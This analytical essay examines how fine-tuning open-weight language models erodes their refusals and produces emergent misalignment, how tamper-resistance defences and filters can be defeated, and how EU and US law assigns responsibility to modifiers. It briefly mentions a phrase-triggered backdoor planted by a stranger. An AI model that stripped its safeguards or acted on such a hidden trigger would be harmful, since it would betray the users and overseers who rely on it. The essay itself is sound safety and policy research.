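
The type of data is only a rough guide to the effect on safety, however. Training on the maths problems that left Llama's refusals intact raised harmful compliance in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety even in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA training on the same maths dataset, presumably because the training settings differed.

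Safety results also vary with the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. Cao and colleagues did each run three times, changing only the seed, and the three results differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that a small Llama model complied with either 73% or 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the seed. A company that retrains a model on the same data with the same settings therefore still has to test the new model.

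In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on harmless instruction data could weaken a model's refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports that as few as 100 harmless examples can seriously damage a model's safety. Screening the training data for harmful content does not prevent this, because the examples are harmless.

### Why a small update reaches so far

An engineer can search a program for every place that calls a changed function, but a neural network uses largely the same weights for every answer. Nothing in fine-tuning prevents the model's other behaviour from changing.

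Every question in the hotel's data gets a helpful reply, so training adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to start its replies helpfully. The model uses the same weights to choose its opening words when somebody asks how to rob a bank, so it may start that reply helpfully too.

For each original model, Cao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the same probe to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, it separated the two kinds as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer begins, however, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the others.

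The network still contained the information that a request was harmful, but this information had weakened at the point where the answer starts. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that turns recognition of harm into a refusal.

The hotel's engineers cannot use this explanation to list the affected functions. Cao and colleagues had to measure each model after training it, and they studied only one behaviour. A second probe, which detected whether a request was long or short, also got worse at the same point in every fine-tuned version, so refusal is probably not the only thing that changes. Engineers also cannot assume that a short run is safe. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, harmful compliance rose by a median of 22 points, and 9 of those points came in the first 25 steps.

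### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Testers would think to check a fine-tuned model's refusals, but it is harder to plan for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after a model they had trained to write insecure code began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

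The bad behaviour may come from something the model had already learned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 27.7% of 2,100 answers were misaligned after narrow training. Repeating the training while blocking one pattern of internal activity reduced the rate to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the first pattern to a model that had not been fine-tuned made it misbehave too.

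If so, testers might predict where problems will appear. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage varied a lot between test questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions it would answer badly afterward. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the reason for the spread as an open question, and nobody has turned these predictions into a way to decide which tests a fine-tuner can skip.

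### Safeguards built to last

Some developers have tried to train refusals that survive fine-tuning, and they often report that their methods withstand thousands of training examples. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best methods have lasted only several hundred training steps when outsiders tested them.

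*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 open-weight models, five of which had defences against tampering, under nine kinds of tampering. It scored the harmfulness of their answers from 0 to 1, and counted only altered models that kept at least 90% of their original score on a general knowledge test. Every model's worst-case harmfulness score was above 0.74. One defence lowered the worst case by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 18% on the knowledge test before any tampering, compared with 45% for the undefended one. Harmless fine-tuning did less damage than deliberate attacks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's harmfulness score averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after attacks.

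Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtering used less than 1% of the training compute and did not measurably harm unrelated abilities. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, and the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about the filtered subject. But they could still use such information when given it, for example through a search tool.

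The resistance to deliberate attack may be weaker than it looked. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested two of the models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse when the attack was set up differently. Their runs lasted only 293 steps, so they do not show how the models would compare after 10,000. Still, the results show that a model's resistance to one kind of attack guarantees little about its resistance to another.

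Filtering also affects what a model knows more than how it behaves. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can build lasting safeguards for technical subjects but not for habits such as refusing harmful requests. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), however, reports that models lost less of their safety under harmless fine-tuning when developers had built it into the first stage of training.

Fine-tuners can also try to repair the damage. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) extracted a small patch from an original model and attached it to other people's fine-tuned versions without retraining. Across eight small Llama models, fine-tuning had lowered the average safety score by 4.9 points, and the patch raised it by about 8.5. In a second family, Qwen, the safety gains came with a larger increase in wrongly refused harmless requests and a larger loss of general ability.

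### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can also assume that its safeguards will fail and measure what the model could do without them. OpenAI did this before it released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. By the time of their August 2026 paper, people were downloading the larger version of gpt-oss more than three million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to withdraw the copies.

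The company's researchers simulated an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. They then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

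In biology, the resulting model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and about as well on a set from the non-profit SecureBio. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3 on every test, and without hints it solved none of the simulated network attacks. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which it treats a capability as a serious danger under its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that the altered model had not reached High in either field.

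This evidence holds up better under fine-tuning than a refusal rate does, because the researchers had already modified the model more harmfully than most users ever will. They acknowledge its limits. Their training data were fairly small and their tools were simple, so an attacker with better tools might get further. They also judged the added risk partly by comparing gpt-oss with other open models of mid-2025, and that comparison goes out of date as new models appear. For the hotel, the tests suggest that its fine-tuned model will not become an expert in biological weapons, but they did not cover whether it will insult guests or help one commit fraud.

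### What fine-tuners publish

It is hard to find out what fine-tuners test in private, so the best evidence is the model card, the page that accompanies a model on a sharing site. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the largest such site. Nearly all had a card, and 75.2% of the cards mentioned safety, but only 21.2% included an acceptable use policy. Many safety sections gave a general warning that the model might produce harmful content but didn't describe how anyone had tested it. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found the same pattern in 100 cards.

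Model cards for lesser-known fine-tuned models contain even less about safety. Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 models derived from four small open-weight models and used a language model to search their cards for any mention of safety aims or measures. It found a mention in 147 cards, or about 5%. For models derived from Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 324 of 3,353, or about 10%. Some of those mentions are statements that the author has removed the model's refusals. Fine-tuners may run tests without publishing them, but Fraser and colleagues think that most well-meaning developers do not know that fine-tuning weakens safety.

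A mention of safety on a model's card is also weak evidence that the model is safe. Han and Takahashi tested one small Llama model that had been fine-tuned on a content-safety dataset, as its card stated. It scored 14 points lower than the original model on general safety and 30 points lower on refusing to help with cyberattacks.

### A change impact analysis for the hotel

The hotel would first record the model version it started from, the data and settings it used, and its reason for the change. It would then go through the developer's evidence item by item.

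| Developer's evidence | After the hotel's fine-tuning | What the hotel should do |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses harmful requests | No longer reliable | Rerun all the tests on the exact version it will use |
| The model accepts harmless requests | May have changed in either direction | Rerun |
| Honesty and general conduct | May have changed far from the subject of hotels | Compare with the original model on unrelated questions |
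| Knowledge and reasoning | Often somewhat worse | Rerun |
| Dangerous knowledge missing because of filtering | Probably still missing | Check its own data and any documents the model can search |
| Worst-case capability | Holds if the hotel's training adds less than the developer's simulated attack did | Compare its data and training with the developer's |

The hotel needs scores for both the original model and its own fine-tuned version, because a single score does not show what the fine-tuning changed. The third row could follow *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which measures how eight kinds of misbehaviour change between the original and the fine-tuned model, and compares the result with a model fine-tuned on similar but harmless data.

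*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues that refusal rates should also be read alongside the knowledge tests. In one of Hossain and colleagues' experiments, a model's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18% while it kept complying with harmful requests. Such a model looks dangerous on a refusal test, although it would be little use to a criminal.

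Running the tests is cheap. Han and Takahashi's set covers harmful requests, cyberattacks, excessive refusal and general ability with 12,538 prompts. If each prompt uses 3,000 tokens, including those used by three judge models, and a million tokens cost a dollar, testing both the original and the fine-tuned model costs about $75. People should also read some of the answers, because automatic judges make mistakes. Reading 1,000 answers at a minute each takes about 17 hours. All this costs a tiny fraction of what Apex.AI spent on certification, so cost is a poor reason to skip the tests, though the hotel has to repeat them every time it retrains.

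Even if the model refused all 440 unsafe requests in the set that Fraser and colleagues used, up to 0.7% of similar requests could still succeed, at 95% confidence. That figure doesn't cover guests who write in other languages or work towards a harmful request over a long conversation, because a public set of single questions includes few such cases.

The hotel could also have started from a model that a stranger had already fine-tuned. If the stranger had trained it to misbehave only when a message contains a certain phrase, it could still answer all 12,538 prompts safely.

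## Legal duties of those who modify a model

European law does not require the hotel chain to run those tests on a chatbot that only answers guests' questions. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts most of its duties on "providers", the people or companies that develop an AI model or system and release it under their own name. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model rarely becomes the provider of that model, but it can become the provider of a high-risk system even if it doesn't change the model's weights.

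### What the original developer owes

The Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put a model in this class if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider of such a model must write technical documentation for the authorities, tell companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

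If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The provider must then also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has worked mainly through technical talks with companies and expects to use its formal powers when talks fail.

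Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to write either set of documentation, unless the model poses a systemic risk. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. To qualify for this exemption, they must publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage. They must also let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and charge nothing for it. The Commission counts a compulsory support contract as a charge, and generally also the collection of users' personal data.

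The usage information must cover the model's capabilities and limitations, so someone who downloads the model gets a small part of what a safety manual contains. But the developer does not have to list assumptions of use or say which test results are unlikely to hold after fine-tuning.

### A third of the original training

The Act does not settle when a fine-tuner becomes a provider, as the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The Commission says this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

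Suppose the hotel's base model has 70 billion parameters and took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The threshold is then 10²⁴ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so each token takes about 4.2 × 10¹¹ operations. If the hotel's 1,600 replies average 500 tokens and the training program goes through them three times, it processes 2.4 million tokens.

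| Fine-tuning run | Tokens | Operations | Distance below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hotel's | 2.4 million | 10¹⁸ | A million times |
| A large company's | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | About 2,400 times |
| One that reaches the line | 2.4 trillion | 10²⁴ | None |

If the developer has not published the original figure and the modifier cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed number instead. This sets the threshold at 3.3 × 10²⁴ for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models. In this example, the threshold would fall thirtyfold, but the large company's run would still be only about one-eightieth of the threshold.

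Even a modifier who exceeds the threshold has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission.

The European Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold in 2025 and set it with future ones in mind. Its *General FAQ* says the threshold is high so that most developers can build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden. The hotel therefore has no duties as a model provider. But it does run an AI system, and such a system must tell people they are dealing with AI unless that is obvious, according to *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown.

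### What a compute threshold misses

The number of operations is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training data. It therefore measures the amount of training, which is a fair guide to how much the model could have learned. Setting the threshold relative to the original model also treats large and small models alike, because a large model needs more operations to train on the same data.

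The amount of training is a poor guide to whether a modified model has become less safe. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, 200 steps of training on harmless data were often enough to weaken a model's refusals. Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, describes institutions that quickly changed what open-weight models could do by fine-tuning them on data sets that were not particularly large. People can also remove a model's refusals by editing the weights directly, with hardly any training.

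The test also doesn't account for successive modifications, because it compares one modification with one original. If three companies in turn each spend 0.8 × 10²⁴ operations on the example model, together they add 80% of its original training compute, but none of them crosses the threshold.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, imagine an organisation that takes a model with systemic risk and fine-tunes it on hateful forum posts. If the organisation does not count as a provider, it has no duty to assess the new model's risks. The original developer has no such duty for the modified version either, because it did not do the fine-tuning. They would keep a compute threshold but add "consequence scanning", a review of the harms the change could introduce or worsen.

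That is much closer to a change impact analysis, and it has the same weakness as the rating of Linux under ISO/PAS 8926, since the people who want to use the software would judge their own change. The Commission could also cover the hate-speech model without a new test, because the one-third threshold is only indicative and a significant change in systemic risk is enough in principle. But the FAQ explains the rule as if the threshold were decisive, so the organisation would have a good argument that it had relied on official advice.

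The guidelines do not apply to liability, so a fine-tuner far below the threshold could still be a manufacturer under the EU's new product-liability directive.

### A new purpose can matter more than new weights

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply to high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and grading students. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The company must then manage the system's risks, document the system and take it through a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements.

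Suppose the hotel chain's personnel department writes a prompt that makes the guest chatbot rank job applicants. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, concludes that in a very similar case the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The prompt would therefore give the hotel chain nearly all the duties of such a provider, although fine-tuning the model on 1,600 replies gave it none of them.

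The boundary is less clear when employees use a general assistant informally. Hacker and Holweg think a company becomes a provider as soon as its staff use ChatGPT for a first screening of a few job candidates, even if people check the results. CERRE finds the answer less clear when staff summarise CVs with an assistant but rank the candidates themselves, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers.

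A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. The first provider can therefore reduce later paperwork by describing changes in advance, such as yearly retraining on new data of the same kind. A general-purpose chatbot usually has no conformity assessment, so there is nothing to compare the modified version with.

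CERRE also describes a hospital in which one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set how sensitive its alarms are. The first system's provider retrains it on newer patients, as its assessment allowed. The alarms may then work less well, although nobody has changed the alarm system and neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

### What the digital omnibus changed

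The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25. Their start date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates, such as an old hiring tool, are exempt until someone significantly changes their design.

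These rules do not cover most of the machines in the earlier examples. The Act left motor vehicles to their own legislation, and the omnibus did the same for machinery, which includes robots. The Commission must write matching AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2, 2028.

The omnibus also requires the original provider of a system to help a company that turns it into a high-risk one. The provider must supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, and it can be fined if it does not. These duties don't apply if the provider has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Draft Commission guidance from May 2026 gives providers another reason to make that statement because, according to Mayer Brown, a system presented as broadly applicable counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk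 uses. Many providers will presumably make the statement, and the companies that most need their help will then have no right to it.

Another paragraph of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any AI model inside it to agree in writing what information, access and help the supplier will give. This resembles the development interface agreement in ISO 26262. Publishers of open-source tools are exempt, but publishers of general-purpose models are not, even if the licence is open. It is hard to see how this would work for a model like gpt-oss, which strangers download millions of times a month, though the developer could publish standard terms for everyone. When CERRE's paper appeared in June, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on responsibilities between companies.

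### Frontier laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers much larger models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it applies to developers who trained, or began to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. That is more than 30 times the number used to train the hotel's base model. Covered developers with revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework. The law addresses catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

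Because fine-tuning counts toward the limit, a developer cannot stay under it by dividing its training into stages. This does not make an outsider who fine-tunes a finished model a developer, because the definition depends on the computing power that the outsider has used or intends to use. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a substantially modified version of its own frontier model, but nobody has to publish one for a version modified by an outsider.

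New York's RAISE Act also focuses on large developers of frontier models, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The text that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further by including models made by distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

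An older California law applies to ordinary fine-tuners. According to the legislative digest of *SB 53*, anyone who makes a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians must publish documentation about the training data. Fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes how the system performs. The law does not require safety tests.

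SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have divided responsibility differently. The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. If the fine-tuning fell below either threshold, the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care that modified versions did not cause mass casualties or comparable harm.

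For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 1047 was 30% of the original training compute, almost the same as the Commission's one-third. Under SB 1047, the original developer would have kept some responsibility for modifications by others that fell below the threshold, whereas the EU's threshold only determines whether the modifier has duties.

### What licences add

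A licence can impose conditions that no legislature has. Four well-known releases show the range.

| Release | Limits on use | Name of a fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 | An acceptable use policy, and a separate licence for companies with over 700 million monthly users | Must begin with "Llama" |
| Google's Gemma 3 | A list of prohibited uses, which anyone passing the model on must also impose | No rule |
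| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Apache 2.0, with a short policy requiring users to obey the law | No rule |
| DeepSeek's R1 | MIT licence, none | No rule |

comma.ai forbids forks with altered safety code from using the openpilot name, whereas Meta requires a distributed Llama model to keep the Llama name even if someone has trained it to stop refusing requests. Meta's rule makes the model's origin easy to trace, but it may also suggest that Meta's safety tests still apply.

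A developer can lose the EU's open-source exemption by restricting how its model is used. The Commission rejects licences that forbid commercial use or require a further licence above a certain number of users, so Llama 3.1 does not qualify. It accepts safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to the public, if the terms are proportionate and do not single out particular groups. A developer could therefore forbid the use of its model in weapons and keep the exemption.

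Normally only the licensor can enforce these terms. Meta can end a user's right to the model, but a hotel guest cannot sue under Meta's policy if a chatbot built on the model insults or defrauds them. Meta also has to discover the breach, which is difficult when the model runs on a private computer. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights at all, since a training program sets them rather than a person. If it does not, the licensor has to rely on a contract, which may not bind somebody who got a copy from a third party. OpenAI and DeepSeek gave up most of this control when they chose permissive licences.

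### How far upstream responsibility should reach

Opponents of SB 1047 thought that the original developer should not be responsible for other people's changes. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who invests in AI start-ups, compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and wanted lawmakers to regulate the application. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected that developers cannot predict every use of their models. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress among the bill's opponents.

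Hacker and Holweg partly agree. They think the original developer generally should not be liable for risks that come only from how someone else applies the model, unless the developer failed to give adequate instructions or warnings. They suggest keeping a copy of the original model so investigators can give both versions the same prompt. If only the fine-tuned version misbehaves, the modifier is at fault.

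The comparison is useful, but it shows only which version causes the harm, not who could have prevented it. If fine-tuning on the hotel's polite replies weakens the model's refusals, the original will pass and the hotel will get the blame, although the developer had better reason to know that harmless fine-tuning often does this.

The argument for holding developers responsible for foreseeable modifications rests largely on cost. Hacker and Holweg argue that one developer of a code-generating model can build in safeguards more cheaply than a thousand downstream companies can. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047. The Commission's reasoning also supports holding developers responsible when their models pose systemic risk. It set the threshold at a third because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the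 risk, which implies that the provider should allow for smaller ones.

Li's objection is strong against a duty to predict what every stranger will do with a model, but it has little force against a duty to fine-tune the model on a few ordinary data sets before release and publish how its refusals change. The developer can do that once, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training.

The EU has adopted a version of the foreseeability test for one kind of harm. From December 2, 2026, the omnibus bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider that did not intend such output still breaks the ban if the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.

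An image generator's provider can hardly argue that a user who bypasses its filter by deleting one line of code has made a significant modification. Fine-tuning on a few dozen pictures is harder to classify, because it uses almost no computation but takes some skill and changes the weights. If courts treat it as significant, developers of open-weight image models will be responsible for little beyond the version they released.

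## What carries over to fine-tuned open-weight models, and what does not

The experience with driving and robot software suggests an answer to the question of who is responsible for a fine-tuned model. The argument has four premises:

1. People can judge a component's safety only in a particular use.
2. The integrator knows that use and can test the component in it.
3. The original developer does not know the use but can state assumptions about it.
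4. A change invalidates the safety evidence it affects, and whoever makes the change has to replace that evidence.

If these hold, whoever fine-tunes and deploys a model is responsible for the result, while the original developer owes documentation and warnings. Dries Buytaert (2026), founder of the open-source publishing system Drupal, reaches a similar conclusion in *Responsibility follows control*. He would hold model creators responsible for testing and the decision to release, distributors for recording where files came from, product builders for what a system may do without human approval, and users for deliberate misuse.

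The argument suits a bus company that retrains Autoware, because the company has a route, test vehicles and a regulator to satisfy. Many people who fine-tune open-weight models have none of these.

### Dangers that do not depend on the use

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, point out that a phishing email looks like any other email, and that the harm is in the web page it links to, which the model never sees. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. Safety engineers reason in the same way about machines. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of a humanoid robot that needs a limit on how hard it can press against a frail person in a care home, while in a factory its most important protection may be a way to switch off its autonomy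 before maintenance staff come near.

Some capabilities, however, are dangerous to publish no matter how most people use them. A model that can find and exploit software flaws helps anyone who downloads it, and the developer cannot choose who does. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports British government tests in which open models trailed closed ones on hacking tasks by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months previously. Narayanan and Kapoor also make exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used.

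This objection adds to the original developer's obligations. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats publishing a model's weights as one way of deploying it. On that view, the developer is the integrator for one use, releasing the model to everybody, and has to test the model for that use. The right kind of test is the worst-case one that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Such a test is still limited evidence because, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it remains unclear how to estimate a model's worst-case behaviour rigorously.

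A general-purpose model also has no operational design domain. McDermid and colleagues describe how hard it was to analyse even an electric motor before anyone had settled the car's design. Each possible layout needed its own analysis, whether the car had one motor for each wheel, one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors only at the back. Nobody could list the uses of a language model the way one can list these layouts.

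The operational design domain can belong to the product instead of the model. Apex.AI's certified software has no such domain either, and the carmaker supplies one. A hospital can limit an assistant to English-speaking adults who arrive at one emergency department, and test it on records of such patients. A company that offers a general chat assistant cannot limit its use this way, so it has to test broadly and watch for problems after launch.

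### Safety cases for models

AI researchers have proposed writing safety cases for general-purpose models themselves. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments into four groups. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the model would not cause one even though it could, or that a credible AI adviser has assessed it as safe. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have taken up the idea, and another paper titled *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, argues that safety cases can help developers demonstrate safety to decision-makers.

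Publishing the weights removes most of these options. The developer's monitoring does not cover downloaded copies, anyone can train away the model's good behaviour, and an adviser's verdict on the original is weak evidence about a modified copy. The argument from inability holds up best, but it gets weaker as fine-tuners add abilities.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise how AI developers use safety cases, objecting that they call a model safe because tests of the finished product found nothing wrong. They argue that in aviation, safety comes from careful engineering decisions throughout development, and tests are only one part of the argument. A safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that merely justifies a decision already made. Fine-tuners can do little about this, because the developer has already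 made most of the important choices. A hospital's own safety case, for example, has to start from whatever the developer documented.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies of borrowing terms such as "safety case" while weakening the methods behind them. They also point out that nobody has settled how much risk from AI is acceptable. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people. A driving system can aim to match a competent and careful driver, but no comparable standard exists for a hotel's chatbot, so a hotel that finds its model complying with 2% of harmful requests cannot tell whether that rate is acceptable.

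Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worries that writing a safety case puts researchers "in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe", according to *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. That is good practice, but the developer still has an interest in publishing the model, so someone outside the company should read the case before release.

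McDermid and colleagues come closest to treating models the way ISO 26262 treats components. They compare a developer's general tests of a model to the analysis of a safety element out of context, and sketch a safety case with connected modules for the general model, the model adapted to a purpose, and the whole system in use. Different parties could write the modules, which would suit open-weight models. Connecting them is still a research problem, because an integrator can't use a finding such as poor performance in unfamiliar conditions until it is turned into a specific question about a specific product.

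### When nobody does the integrator's work

Someone who runs a model on a home computer is their own integrator, like a driver who installs openpilot. If they act on a wrong answer, they are usually the one who gets hurt. This arrangement is much less satisfactory when they use the model to advise other people, because those people did not choose the model and no assessor has checked it for them.

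Fine-tuners also object that they cannot afford the tests. The general tests are cheap, at about $75 for the hotel, but tests for a serious use are expensive. Showing with 95% confidence that a medical assistant misses fewer than one emergency in a thousand requires testing it on 3,000 emergencies without a miss. If a doctor needs five minutes to decide the correct answer for each, that is 250 hours of work. The cases can be reused after retraining, provided nobody trains the model on them. A group of hospitals can afford this, but a two-person company probably cannot, and should then choose a less dangerous use.

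Even well-funded fine-tuners may not recognise a risk they have created, because they often know only part of how the original developer made the model (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*).

Williams and colleagues suggest that some fine-tuners might eventually have to register with an authority and show that their changes keep the risk acceptable, for example because the original safety case still holds. These duties would apply to people who modified a regulated model and either knowingly made significant changes to its safeguards or had other reasons to suspect an unacceptable risk.

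The hotel chain would probably escape, because it did not know that its polite replies could weaken the model's refusals. A fine-tuner who runs no tests also has less reason to suspect a problem than one who does. The proposal partly addresses this, since an explicit warning from the original developer could count as a reason for suspicion, but much then depends on whether developers publish such warnings.

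### Warnings without recalls

A developer can write assumptions of use for a model as easily as for a message component, but it has no list of the people who need to read them. Developers cannot recall published weights or source code, but a maintainer can fix a bug in source code with a few lines that others can copy into their forks. Correcting a model usually means releasing new weights, so each fine-tuner has to download them, repeat the fine-tuning and test the result.

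Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that nobody can make fine-tuners adopt a correction. Their framework, by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, therefore puts the most important decision before release. They would set a lower limit on dangerous capabilities for open models than for closed ones, because the developer cannot add protection later. If the risk is tolerable only with safeguards, they recommend opening access in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then other users got access through Z.AI's servers, and finally the company published the weights.

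The rule that a change invalidates the evidence it affects carries over to models, but it saves a fine-tuner little work because fine-tuning can affect almost any behaviour. Tse and colleagues also want developers to retest after material changes, including a new way of releasing the model. This is a useful addition because when a company publishes a model it previously offered only through its own servers, the weights stay the same but the evidence about its monitoring and filters no longer applies.

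### Filters on a machine the user controls

Functional safety deals with harm from malfunctions, not harm that someone causes on purpose. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) keeps the traditional division between safety, which concerns the harm a system does to its surroundings, and security, which concerns the harm its surroundings do to it. A malicious fine-tuner causes both kinds of harm, first by defeating the model's safeguards and then by using the model against other people.

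A filter that screens requests to a model and the model's answers resembles the panda, the processor that checks openpilot's commands. Some developers publish a filter model alongside their weights, such as Qwen3Guard, which Casper and colleagues mention. An owner who installs a fork can change the panda's rules. Whoever controls the computer can change a filter in the same way, so the filter's value depends on who that is.

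If a hospital runs a model and a filter on its own server, patients and nurses cannot remove the filter, so it works as a safety layer. A person running both at home can delete the filter in a minute, so it does not stop a competent criminal. Tse and colleagues still recommend supplying one, because it prevents accidental misuse, deters unsophisticated users and gives other developers something to build on.

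Fine-tuning the main model does not change a separate filter's weights, so tests of how well the filter recognises harmful requests remain valid. Tests of how well it recognises harmful answers need repeating, because the fine-tuned model may word its answers differently.

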